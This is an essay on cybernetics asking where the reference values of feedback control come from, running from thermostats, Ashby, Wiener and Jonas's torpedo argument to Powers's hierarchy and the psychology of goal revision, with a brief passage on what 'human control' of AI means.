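# Who sets the reference values in cybernetic accounts of collective control

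## What does a feedback loop do with a reference value?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in the 1940s after the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the root of "governor", as he explains in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. A thermostat does this, as does a helmsman who watches the compass and moves the wheel. Cyberneticians soon hoped to understand governments and economies in the same terms.

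A feedback system keeps some quantity, the controlled variable, near a value that engineers call the setpoint, target or reference value. The theory of feedback explains in detail how the system stays near that value, but critics object that cybernetics doesn't explain where the value comes from. The objection is most awkward for collective control, where a town, a state or all of humanity is supposed to be in control and nobody can identify who set the reference value. How much weight the objection deserves depends on what a feedback loop does with its reference value.

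### The parts of a loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, names the parts of a feedback loop using the standard teaching example, a heated house. A sensor measures the controlled variable, the room temperature. A controller subtracts the measurement from the reference value to get the error. An actuator, here the furnace, heats the room in response to the error. Heat escapes through the walls and roof, faster when it is windy or a door is open. This heat loss is a disturbance, which is anything outside the loop that would change the controlled variable if the loop did nothing.

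The furnace in the chapter is either on or off. It lights when the room temperature falls a little below the reference value and goes out when it rises a little above. On the chapter's example day, the outside air stays at 50°F and the thermostat starts at 55°F. At six in the morning the setting jumps to 65°F, and the furnace warms the room to the new value and then cycles around it. The furnace produces the change in temperature, but the decision that 65°F is right for breakfast comes from somewhere else.

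Engineers call the feedback negative because the action opposes the error. Wiener stressed that such a system responds to actual rather than expected performance. His example is a lift whose outer door opens only when the car has arrived. If the door opened when the car was merely expected, a passenger might step into an empty shaft. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, adds that the mechanism calculates its correction from the distance between the result and "a pre-specified goal".

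Strictly speaking, a feedback loop holds its measurement steady. The textbook chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who had orders to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Whoever sets up a loop must therefore choose both what to measure and what value the measurement should have, and the loop can't correct a mistake in either choice, however well it regulates.

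### The equation

A little algebra shows where the reference value enters. Ignore how the temperature changes from minute to minute and ask only where it settles. Let *v* be the temperature of the room, in degrees above what it would be with no heating. Let *r* be the reference value on the same scale, and let *d* be the disturbance, counted as the number of degrees by which it would shift the room if the heating did not respond. Suppose the heating acts in proportion to the error. The gain, *g*, is the strength of its action for each degree of error. Then

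action = g(r − v)

v = action + d

Putting the first line into the second gives v = g·r − g·v + d. Collecting the terms in *v* on one side and dividing by 1 + g gives

**v = (g·r + d) / (1 + g)**

The table shows the results at a gain of 20 for a calm day, for a cold spell that would by itself cool the room by 4.2 degrees, and for a calm day on which somebody has turned the dial up to 25.

| Reference value *r* | Disturbance *d* | Error *r − v* | Heating | Room *v* |
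|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 21 | −4.2 | 1.2 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.2 | 23.8 | 23.8 |

The cold spell lowers the room's temperature by only 0.2 degrees, because the slightly larger error produces four more degrees of heating. Turning the dial by four degrees changes the temperature by 3.8. In a loop with gain g, each degree of disturbance changes the room's temperature by 1/(1 + g), here 1/21 of a degree, while each degree of change in the reference value changes it by g/(1 + g), here 20/21. The same gain makes the room almost insensitive to the weather and almost perfectly responsive to the dial.

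The room also settles a degree short of 21 on the calm day. This simple loop heats only while there is an error, so some error has to remain. Raising the gain shrinks the error, and with *g* at 100 the room would reach 20.8. The textbook's example is a car with cruise control set to 65 mph. If the controller sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, without a speedometer reading, a 1% slope slows the car to 60. With feedback and a loop gain of 100, the same slope slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour, though the car now runs at about 64.4 on the flat. If designers raise the gain too far, the corrections overshoot and the loop becomes unstable, as when a loudspeaker squeals because its own microphone picks it up.

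The chapter mentions a common remedy for the leftover error, which is to move the reference value until the output reaches "the true desired value". In the room, this means setting the dial to 22.05 to get 21. The remedy shows that *r* is separate from what somebody wants, because the person adjusting the dial is comparing the room with a desired temperature that isn't represented in the loop.

Nothing in the equation fixes *r*. The gain is a property of the equipment and the disturbance comes from the world; given those two, the equation yields a temperature for any reference value. It can also be solved for the *r* that would produce a desired *v*, but then something else has to supply the desired *v*. *Perceptual Control Theory*, by Powers, Abbott and colleagues, derives an equation of the same form for living organisms and lists the reference signal and the disturbance as its two independent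 variables, meaning that neither depends on anything else in the loop. Kwakernaak and Sivan's engineering text *Analysis of Linear Control Systems* defines the reference variable as the "prescribed value" of the controlled variable. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as the science of AI agents, gives the same law, also with *r* as an input.

A more accurate feedback loop does not correct a bad reference value. Raising the gain brings the controlled variable *v* closer to the reference value *r*, whatever *r* is. A heating system set to 35 degrees can hold a nursery at that temperature with no more error than one set to 21. The error signal measures only the distance from the setting, so it cannot show that 35 degrees is too hot.

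The textbook chapter describes thermostats that use a motion detector to learn from a household's comings and goings what temperature it wants at each hour. Although these thermostats appear to choose for themselves, *r* is the output of a second mechanism, which has its own rule for turning people's habits into settings. The equation for the heating stays the same, and who decides the temperature depends on that rule and the people whose habits it follows.

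### Ashby's regulator and controller

Gains and degrees are better suited to describing a heating system than a parliament. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a more general account that needs no numbers and separates holding a target from choosing it.

Ashby calls the quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive its essential variables. A mouse that meets a cat may survive, whether crouching, running or missing an ear, or it may end up in pieces. Ashby divides the possible states of the essential variables into an acceptable set, which he writes η, and the rest. For a thermostatically controlled water bath, the acceptable set might be every temperature between 36 and 37°C, and for an automatic pilot it is a range of yaw, pitch and roll. A reference value is the special case in which the acceptable set contains only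 one state.

In regulation, a disturbance *D* acts on the environment *T*, the part of the situation that the regulator *R* must take as given. This can push the outcome *E*, the state in which the essential variables end up, out of the acceptable set. *R* receives information about *D* and also acts on *T* to keep *E* within that set.

Ashby turns this into a game. *D* picks a row in the table below, *R* sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome.

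| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

Suppose *R*'s target is *a*. It responds to row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and gets *a* every time. Each row also contains a *b* and a *c*, so *R* could get either just as reliably with different responses. In Ashby's next table, with five rows and four columns, *R* can always get *a*, can get *b* only against some of *D*'s moves, and can never get *c*, which appears nowhere in the table. *T* therefore limits which targets are worth choosing, but when several are achievable, as in the small table, it does not determine which one is chosen.

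This is the point at which Ashby, in section 11/14 of the book, brings in one more letter. Let a controller, *C*, decide which outcome is to be the target, and let *R* obey. The diagram becomes:

```
D ──→ T ──→ E
│     ↑
└───→ R ←── C
```

The system now has two independent inputs, *C* and *D*. If *R* is a perfect regulator and *C* specifies *a*, the outcome is *a*, whatever *D* does. *C* can also specify a sequence, say *a, b, a, c, c, a*, and the outcomes will follow that order regardless of the disturbances. Ashby concludes that perfect regulation by *R* gives *C* complete control over the outcome. He then describes the arrangement as a communication channel in which *R* and *T* together transmit everything from *C* to *E* and nothing from *D*. The heated room is an imperfect channel of this kind, passing on 20/21 of every change in the dial and 1/21 of every change in the weather.

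In the game, *R* sees *D*'s move before responding, whereas a thermostat responds to a cold flask in the water bath only once the water starts to cool. Ashby calls such a device an error-controlled regulator and shows that it can never be perfect, because the better it holds the outcome constant, the less information it receives about the disturbance. It has to let small errors through to prevent large ones. A controller who works through feedback therefore has nearly complete control at best, which is enough for most purposes.

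*R* regulates by keeping the outcome at a given target, or inside a given set, despite disturbances. *C* chooses and changes the targets, which may be called direction-setting. If *R* is missing or incompetent, *D* will determine the outcome even if *C* has chosen *a*. *R* can force *a*, *b* or *c* without *C*, but has no basis for preferring any of them, and Ashby assumes throughout the book that something outside the theory has already supplied that basis. One person can do both jobs, for example by adjusting the dial and then stoking the stove by hand, but the jobs are different, and someone can be good at one and very bad at the other.

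### Societies, and humanity as controller

Wiener and Ashby both meant their ideas to apply beyond machines and animals. Wiener argued that society "can only be understood" through its messages and its means of communication, and he noted that Ampère had used the word cybernetics for political science more than a century earlier. Ashby expected the subject to reveal parallels between machine, brain and society, and he counted declining societies and faltering economies among the problems it might help to treat. He also applied his theory to dictatorship. A regulator with few possible responses can cancel only a few kinds of disturbance, so he reasoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, however total it looked, was only that of one man. He added that this remained to be tested. Most of the letters in Ashby's diagram are easy to translate into politics. *D* might be a failed harvest,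 *T* the economy, *R* a ministry and *E* the price of bread. The controller, *C*, is harder to identify. In a house it is whoever sets the thermostat, but the members of a society who might fill the role are themselves part of *T*, and they want different things. Ashby's diagram has a single *C* and does not show what happens when several controllers pull one variable towards different values.

The gap matters when people speak of humanity controlling AI. In September 2026, Stan's *Always under human control* (2026) reported talks in which the Chinese leader Xi Jinping told President Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. At Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).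 "Human control" might mean that AI systems stay within their limits, which is a claim about *R*, or that humans decide what the limits are, which is a claim about *C*. Much of the technical work concerns *R*. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for example, likens training generative AI by feedback to early cybernetics, since both push outputs towards a goal that somebody has already fixed.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find the same omission in existing definitions of control, which tend to include a process for reaching desired outcomes but no link to why anyone desires them. Their own definition requires the ability both to set attainable goals and to achieve them reliably. They distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to get there, much as Ashby distinguished *C* from *R*. Humanity is far less clearly an entity in this sense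 than a householder is. A loop that holds AI systems to a limit works equally well whether a parliament, a company or another AI system set the limit, so proof that the loop works is no evidence that humanity chose the limit.

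## Does feedback explain having a goal, or only serving one?

The founders of cybernetics hoped that feedback would explain purpose itself, as well as how a system stays on course. Philosophers call explanation by purposes teleology, and the success of mechanistic physics since the seventeenth century had made many of them doubt that it belonged in science. If a feedback loop is enough to give a system its own goal, that largely answers the objection that cybernetics never explains where the reference value comes from.

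### The 1943 definition

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made the claim before cybernetics had a name. Their short essay grew out of war work, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

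Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object by the changes it produces in its surroundings and the outside events that change it, leaving aside its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is also teleological if negative feedback controls it. A snake striking at a frog acts purposefully but not teleologically, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it.

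The definition excludes many machines. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but somebody can also fire it at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", because signals from the target keep changing its course.

This was an advance because older accounts of teleology seemed to need a later event, the hit, to cause an earlier one, the turn of the rudder. In the torpedo, a present error causes the turn, and the hit comes afterwards. Under this account, a system can also change course constantly while doing nothing except regulation. Ashby later gave the example of a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

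Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, and defend them by appeal to voluntary action. Somebody who decides to drink a glass of water doesn't command particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. People "merely trip the purpose and the reaction follows automatically". A patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to do the same thing swings the glass more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine whose feedback overshoots behaves in much the same way, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

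The comparison is impressive as physiology, but it counts against the larger claim. The patient still wants the water as much as anybody else does, even though the feedback has failed. Feedback does not account for the healthy drinker's purpose either, because somebody has to "trip" that purpose before the loop starts working.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the definition of behaviour, to the criteria for purpose, and to the idea that a system reaches a final condition. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that he had objected to almost everything in the essay. The idea of a final condition is certainly awkward, because a torpedo that misses, runs out of fuel and sinks also ends in a definite relation to another object, the sea floor. Feedback rules out the sea floor as the goal, since the steering never corrected for distance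 from it. Feedback deals less well with a torpedo that homes on the sound of propellers and hits a noisy decoy, because the loop has reduced its error to zero. We can call this a miss only if we know that the navy wanted to sink a ship, and the navy's wishes are not part of the torpedo's behaviour.

### Jonas and the torpedo pilot

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas published the best-known critique of this account in 1953, naming the political scientist Karl Deutsch among his targets. According to Sachs, in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas left it to specialists to judge cybernetics as a branch of engineering. He objected to the philosophical claim that a single set of mechanical concepts explained machines, animals and thought alike. His argument uses the torpedo from the 1943 essay and varies who steers it:

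1. A human pilot steers a torpedo into a ship. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is his instrument.
2. A regulator that links sensors to rudder replaces the pilot. The regulator has no purpose of its own, and fitting it doesn't give one to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo is still an instrument of somebody's purpose.
3. The pilot returns, under a commander who treats him as a tool. For the commander, pilot and regulator are interchangeable, since either will get the torpedo to the ship. But the pilot still has purposes, and the regulator has none.
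4. The same behaviour can therefore come from something that has a purpose and from something that only serves one.

Jonas concluded that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. His conclusion follows if the steps of his argument are sound, because the 1943 definition of purpose is based only on behaviour and so can't capture a difference that doesn't affect behaviour.

The most doubtful step is the claim that the regulator has no purpose of its own, which a cybernetician would say is the very point in dispute. According to Sachs, Jonas argues for it on the ground that the regulator can no more resist the growth of entropy, the general tendency of ordered things to run down, than the rest of the torpedo can. Behind this argument is Jonas's view that living things have goals because they have needs. An animal is separate from its surroundings but must keep taking food from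 them to go on existing, a condition he called "needful freedom". Finding food therefore matters to the animal, whereas a torpedo can sit on its rack for a year without missing anything. On this view, feedback may be necessary for purposive behaviour, but no amount of feedback can create a need.

Jonas believed that need is real because human beings, being alive, know it from the inside. He thought this experience also lets them recognize other living things. An observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else would see atoms passing through temporary arrangements and would have no reason to single out some of the arrangements as alive. Villalobos and Ward, in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, regard this as a problematic anthropomorphism, since Jonas credits every organism, however simple, with a kind of concern for its own preservation. They may well be right about bacteria,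 but the torpedo argument would still hold, because it needs only one clear case of having a purpose, and the pilot is one.

Jonas also charged cyberneticians with exempting themselves from their theory. A scientist who writes that purpose is only error-controlled behaviour is trying to discover something and persuade readers of it, and presumably doesn't think of that aim as a setting that somebody else installed. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is open to the charge. It bases the concept of purpose on the "awareness" of voluntary activity, which people know from their own case, and then applies the concept to machines on the basis of outward behaviour alone. Cyberneticians could accept that their own aims are reference values too, and later ones did bring the observer into the system. But they would still have to explain where the observer's reference values came from.

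### Ashby and Wiener on goals from outside

Three years after Jonas's critique, Ashby wrote in section 12/1 of his book that before anyone can undertake regulation, or even discuss it, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". For example, a cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet, and a room must be hot if it is for incubating but cold if it is for refrigerating. Ashby says he assumes throughout the book that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal", by which he means the acceptable set.

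Ashby avoids the mistake Jonas alleged, since he doesn't claim that the regulator supplies its own goal. But he also leaves out the difference Jonas cared about. The cat will suffer if it stays wet, whereas the refrigerating room won't suffer if it warms up, although its owner may. In Ashby's theory, both have an acceptable set. That is reasonable for working out how a regulator must be built, but the omission is more serious when the regulator is a ministry, because there the "outside considerations" are what people argue about in politics.

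Wiener called what was missing "know-what", by which people determine "what our purposes are to be" as well as how to accomplish them. Near the end of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he complains that American newspapers had been boasting of the country's "know-how" since the atomic bomb. He thought the country had much less know-what. His example is a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. The engineer had no particular interest in the music, but was fascinated by the mechanism and by how cleverly its inventor had made it work. Wiener considered this attitude admirable in a schoolboy but worrying in somebody on whom the country's future depended.

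A few pages later Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. In feedback terms there is no error, because the father received the hundred pounds set as the reference value. Wiener worried that people would accept decisions from machines because the machines were so skillful, without asking about the principles behind those decisions.

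He applied the same thought to government. In December 1948, Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a governing machine that would collect information about production, markets and average human psychology, then work out how a situation was most likely to develop. Dubarle thought it would make the state the best-informed player in every game, able to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Wiener considered such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that a person or group would use it to increase their control over everybody else. The machine would add greatly to its holder's know-how without adding to anyone's know-what.

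Wiener thought a machine could be made of people. Bureaus, armies and corporations can use them as cogs, he wrote, and whatever an organisation uses as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". This comes close to Jonas's commander and pilot, but Jonas insists that the pilot still has purposes, while Wiener stresses that those purposes may make no difference to where the torpedo goes. Both can be true of a society. Its members have goals, but it doesn't follow that any of those goals set the reference values its institutions work to.

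### Does a theory of regulation need a theory of value?

The simplest defence of cybernetics is that it was never meant to explain what it is to have a goal, though Jonas assumed that it had to. Nobody rejects the theory of engines because it leaves out where drivers should go. Wiener himself drew a boundary of this kind in *God and Golem, Inc*, where he connects power with control, and the evaluation of human purposes with ethics. Defenders who take this view reject only Jonas's assumption, and can accept everything he says about the torpedo.

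This defence works well for Ashby, who had said as much, but poorly for the 1943 essay, in which Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful and wrote that no qualitative difference between machines and living organisms had appeared so far. The defence also limits what cybernetics can explain about how a society controls its future. If the theory covers regulation and leaves values to ethics, it can show how a government might hold unemployment at 4%, but not why the target is 4% or who chose it.

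### Can a history make a goal the system's own?

A bolder reply is to deny Jonas's premise that the self-steering torpedo merely carries out somebody else's purpose. Its designers built the goal into the mechanism, where it stays. Even if the country that fired the torpedo surrendered before it hit, and everyone who had wanted the ship sunk changed their minds, the torpedo would keep turning towards the ship. The goal therefore doesn't depend on what anybody currently wants.

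Much of this question depends on what "intrinsic" means. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces to Aristotle and Kant the distinction between extrinsic purpose, which a maker or user gives to a thing such as a knife, and intrinsic purpose, which an organism has through its own activity of growing, surviving and reproducing. When Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, they meant that the goal shows up in how it performs. Jonas asked whose goal it was. The torpedo's history of design supports the description by Rosenblueth and colleagues, but it also implies that the goal belongs to the designers.

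Wiener distinguished a machine's constraints, which are fixed, from its preferences, which it can change by learning from experience. He warned that a chess machine that learns may turn "without notice" into a machine doing a quite different task if the rules of chess are not among its constraints. Nobody would have chosen the new task, so it would be hard to call it somebody else's purpose, but that doesn't make it the machine's own. A wiring fault could also leave a machine steadily pursuing something nobody had chosen, and most people would call that a breakdown. Anyone defending the reply still has to explain, without appealing to the owners' wishes, how a machine that has acquired a goal differs from one that has gone wrong.

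Evolution seems to offer a history without a designer. In 1974 the biologist Ernst Mayr declared the problem of teleology solved. He argued that organisms are goal-directed because a genetic program produced by natural selection controls them. The philosophers Millikan and Neander likewise hold that organisms have purposes because natural selection designed them. On this account a cat's reference values come from its ancestry, and no earlier mind had to want the cat to be dry. If this is right, the premise that a goal must start as some agent's purpose is false.

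Not all critics accept that this explains purpose. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* records a continuing dispute over whether such accounts bring teleology into natural science or reduce it to a by-product of evolutionary mechanics. Nahas sides with Jonas and other philosophers who hold that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it, and natural selection isn't an agent. Even if the evolutionary account is right about cats, it doesn't fully explain human goals. Evolution gave people a strong liking for sugar, but a person on a diet may wish it hadn't. By any historical test the liking is theirs, yet they are trying to act on a different reference value. The account is even harder to apply to a society. States compete and copy one another's institutions, but they don't reproduce as animals do, and a policy isn't right for a country merely because earlier countries that followed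 it lasted.

### Can a mechanism have needs?

Sachs, whose reply takes Jonas most seriously, agrees that the feedback in a torpedo can't account for need, but denies Jonas's further claim that no mechanism could. He relies on work in theoretical biology by Moreno, Mossio and others, who argue that organisms contain a different kind of causal circle. In a living cell, the membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions build and repair the membrane. Each such part constrains the flow of matter and energy through the cell in a way that helps maintain the other parts, and so the whole. Moreno and Mossio call this arrangement closure. A cell soon ceases to exist if this circle stops, whereas a torpedo still exists after its guidance loop is switched off, because the loop steers the torpedo but doesn't build or repair it.

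If this is right, need has an ordinary causal explanation, and we can explain why the cell has something at stake and the torpedo doesn't. Jonas's distinction between the pilot and the regulator would hold without his doctrine that only the living can recognise life. I think this is the most promising of the replies for organisms. Nahas, who discusses this approach under the name "the Autonomy Theory", finds that it concentrates on how purpose is physically realised and gives a limited account of what the purposes are.

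That restriction matters a good deal outside biology. Self-maintenance can explain the goal of staying alive, and that goal rules out some courses of action, as Ashby's essential variables do. But most decisions a person or a country faces are among the courses that remain. A country can survive with high taxes or low ones, and with a large army or hardly any, much as the regulator in Ashby's small table could secure *a*, *b* or *c* with equal ease. A further loop added to choose among these options would need a reference value as well.

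## Can higher loops supply the goals, in a person or in a society?

Cyberneticians usually explain a reference value as the output of another loop. A householder who turns up a thermostat, for example, is a control system too. She compares the room's warmth with the warmth she wants and moves the dial in response to the difference. Her output, the position of the dial, is the heating system's reference value.

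The equation for the heated room shows what her loop adds. Let *w* be the temperature she wants, and suppose she sets the dial in proportion to the gap between *w* and the room's actual temperature, with a gain of *h*:

r = h(w − v)

Putting this into v = (g·r + d) / (1 + g) and collecting the terms in *v* gives

**v = (g·h·w + d) / (1 + g + g·h)**

If both gains are 20 and she wants 21 degrees, the room settles at 19.95. The cold spell that lowered the temperature by 0.2 degrees with a single loop now lowers it by 0.01 degrees. The setting *r* no longer appears in the equation, so the householder's loop does explain the setting. But *w* has taken its place, and nothing in the equation fixes *w*. She may want 21 degrees because her baby sleeps well at that temperature, in which case a third loop sets *w* and needs its own reference value.

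Such a regress is harmless if it ends somewhere sensible. Ashby and the American control theorist William Powers each proposed a biological endpoint.

### Ashby's second loop

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how something that works like a machine can learn. His main example is a kitten in front of a fire. A kitten that has never met a fire may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat regulates its own skin temperature by sitting at a comfortable distance, moving back when the fire burns fiercely and closer when it burns low. Ashby calls behaviour adaptive when it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits, such as about 0.06 to 0.18 per cent for blood glucose.

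Ashby's explanation uses two loops. The first is the animal's ordinary interaction with its surroundings, in which it sees the fire, moves, feels the heat and moves again. The second does nothing while the essential variables stay well inside their limits. When one of them approaches a limit, the second loop keeps changing the first at random until the variable comes back. The arrangement in force at that moment then stays. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. In lecture notes, Di Paolo (2006) describes it as a regulator that copes with one type of disturbance and reorganises itself to cope with another, and distinguishes the two types by timescale.

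Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the idea. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends out a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and this current pushes the other three magnets. The direction and strength of the connections determine whether all four magnets settle at the centre or swing off to one side. Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 settings, so the four switches offer 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the settings from a table of random numbers. A switch moves to its next setting only while its unit's magnet is about 45 degrees or more from the centre.

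In one test of his homeostat, Ashby ran a single unit whose current fed back to its own magnet, then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings that failed before the fourth one worked. In another test he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of doing until he had finished the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but it became unstable when he removed the fibre. An automatic pilot with its ailerons connected backwards would keep increasing an aeroplane's roll, whereas a homeostat in its place would do so only until its switches began to move.

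In these tests, the machine changed only the means by which it reached its goals. The centre and the 45-degree limit stayed where Ashby had put them. The second loop can produce new goals only when they serve existing ones, as in an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer that Ashby describes. Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that cut off the current. The rat jumped, squealed and bit the grill until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal as soon as the shock began. Reaching the pedal had become a goal because it served the older goal of avoiding the shock.

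Ashby also shows how easily an outsider can change what such a system pursues. Suppose a system keeps reorganising itself unless an incoming signal stays between 0 and 10. If the signal equals 5a − 20, where *a* is some quantity in the surroundings, the system ends up holding *a* between 4 and 6. If somebody changes the signal to 5a + 5, the system ends up holding *a* between −1 and 1. Similarly, a light-seeking machine heads for red places if its sensor has a red filter, and for green places if the filter is green.

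Ashby even acted as a trainer. He pushed the homeostat's first magnet, and whenever the second moved the same way, he forced the third past its limit. After two of these punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it continued to do so in later tests. The machine contained only the limit, which Ashby used to impose his own rule that the first two magnets should move in opposite directions. Somebody who can push another system's essential variables can supply many of its lower goals without changing its highest ones. Employers and governments are in a similar position because people need wages and want to avoid prison.

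For animals, Ashby traces goals back to the genes. He lists six things that inheritance would have to specify in an ultrastable animal, including which variables are essential and how the trigger points of the second loop relate to their limits. Natural selection could build this mechanism in small steps, since each step would improve the animal's chance of survival. On this account, the regress of goals ends with natural selection, which has no goal itself. The Cybernetics Society reproduces some aphorisms from Ashby's card index. One describes the goals of a species as "what natural selection has driven it to", and another calls the species "fundamentally aimless".

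He also had a general argument that the series must end in something fixed or something external. In Ashby, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, the organisation of a system means the rule that takes its present state to its next one. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sets out the steps:

1. If the rule seems to change with the system's own state, a larger rule that covers both cases was there all along and hasn't changed.
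2. If the rule changes with an outside input, the system has not reorganised itself.
3. If we count the source of the input as part of the system, we are back at the first step.

For goals, this means that a stack of loops, however tall, either has a fixed rule for setting its highest reference value or receives that value from outside. A loop added at the top can set the reference value of the loop below it, but its own reference value must still come from one of these two sources.

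### Powers's hierarchy

The knee jerk and similar reflexes are feedback loops that resist changes in muscle length or tendon tension, so they should oppose the brain when it tries to move a leg. Powers and colleagues propose that the brain leaves the reflexes switched on and changes their reference values, so that the reflexes themselves move the leg. They extend this to the whole nervous system, in which each level controls its own kind of perception by setting reference values for the level below, and only the lowest level produces muscle force.

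Powers and colleagues list eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation up through relationships, sequences and programs to principles and "system concepts" such as physics, government, religion or the self. If we ask why a man is pressing a doorbell, each successive answer gives a higher reference value. He wants the bell to ring so that Aunt Mary will open the door. He may be visiting her because he believes in keeping in touch with relatives, and that principle may be part of his idea of what a family is. Powers and colleagues call the list tentative, especially at the top.

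No twelfth level sets the reference values of the eleventh. Powers and colleagues rely instead on reorganisation, a process they took from Ashby's work on trial and error. Genes specify reference values for certain variables in the body. While one of these variables is away from its reference value, connections in the brain keep changing at random, and the changes slow down and stop as the error shrinks. The inherited values only start and stop this search, and don't specify whether a person becomes a Methodist or joins a trade union.

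Some of the evidence for inherited reference values is good. In experiments that Powers and colleagues cite, rats that had to press a lever for all their food ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. They changed how much they pressed to keep their intake steady, as a control system does under a large disturbance. But food is an easy case, and no experiment of this kind connects an inherited value with a person's religion or view of government.

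The theory also has a gap that better experiments wouldn't close. By Ashby's definition of trial and error, each new trial only has to differ from the last, and the process stops at the first one that relieves the irritation. Two people with identical inherited reference values can therefore stop in different places. One may end up in a monastery and the other on a trading floor, both warm, fed and rested. Their inheritance explains why each searched for a way of life and why neither chose one that would starve them, but the difference between them comes from chance and from what each encountered. Parents, teachers and employers create much of what people encounter, so the top of one person's hierarchy depends partly on other people's goals.

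### Why do people raise their own goals?

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether nested loops describe human motivation at all. Two prominent critics, Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, pointed out that people who reach a goal often set a harder one. A runner who meets her goal of 50 minutes may aim for 48 in the next race. Her error was zero, and she deliberately created a new error by raising her goal, which psychologists call positive discrepancy creation. This looks like the reverse of what a thermostat does, since, according to *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* (1991), a thermostat's every action serves to keep the deviation from its setting at zero.

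Control theorists reply that a higher loop raises the lower loop's goal. In *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior*, Klein (1991) doesn't dispute that the original form of control theory describes human behaviour inadequately, but he considers the criticism inappropriate and reaches a different conclusion about the theory's usefulness.

The reply works in principle, because creating a discrepancy at one level can be a way of removing a discrepancy at another. For example, a student has ten days to read a 300-page book and sets herself a goal of 30 pages a day. After five days she has averaged 25, which leaves 175 pages, so she raises her daily goal to 35. This widens the gap between her daily goal and her performance, but it only serves to reduce the error in the higher loop, whose goal is to finish the book on time.

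Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen (1996), in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, tested how often people set goals above their past performance. Participants worked on four intellectual tasks over several trials and chose how many problems to do on each. Control theory in its simple form predicts that people continually reduce the gap between past performance and future goals. Goals above past performance should therefore have become rare with practice, but they were still fairly common after participants had long experience of the tasks.

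Phillips and colleagues then used regression to separate discrepancies driven by the goal from those driven by performance. The distinction matters because someone who keeps the same goal after a bad trial now has a goal above past performance, even though they haven't raised it. Three measures predicted the two types of discrepancy, with varying success across the four tasks: need for achievement, the belief that effort will lead to performance, and the belief that performance will lead to something else worth having. The last measure fits control theory best because it treats the task goal as a means to a higher one, but its uneven success makes it weak support for a definite hierarchy.

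The experiment counts heavily against a single loop with a fixed reference value. It can't distinguish Bandura and Locke's theory from one with more loops, because both predict that people will raise their goals. The circumstances in which people raise them might distinguish the two, and a later review creates a difficulty for the simplest hierarchy. Theobald et al. (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, combined 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The size of the gap between goal and performance predicted how much they changed their goals. The student with the book did the opposite, as anyone with a fixed total to reach by a fixed date must. She raised her goal because she had fallen behind, and would have lowered it if she had been ahead.

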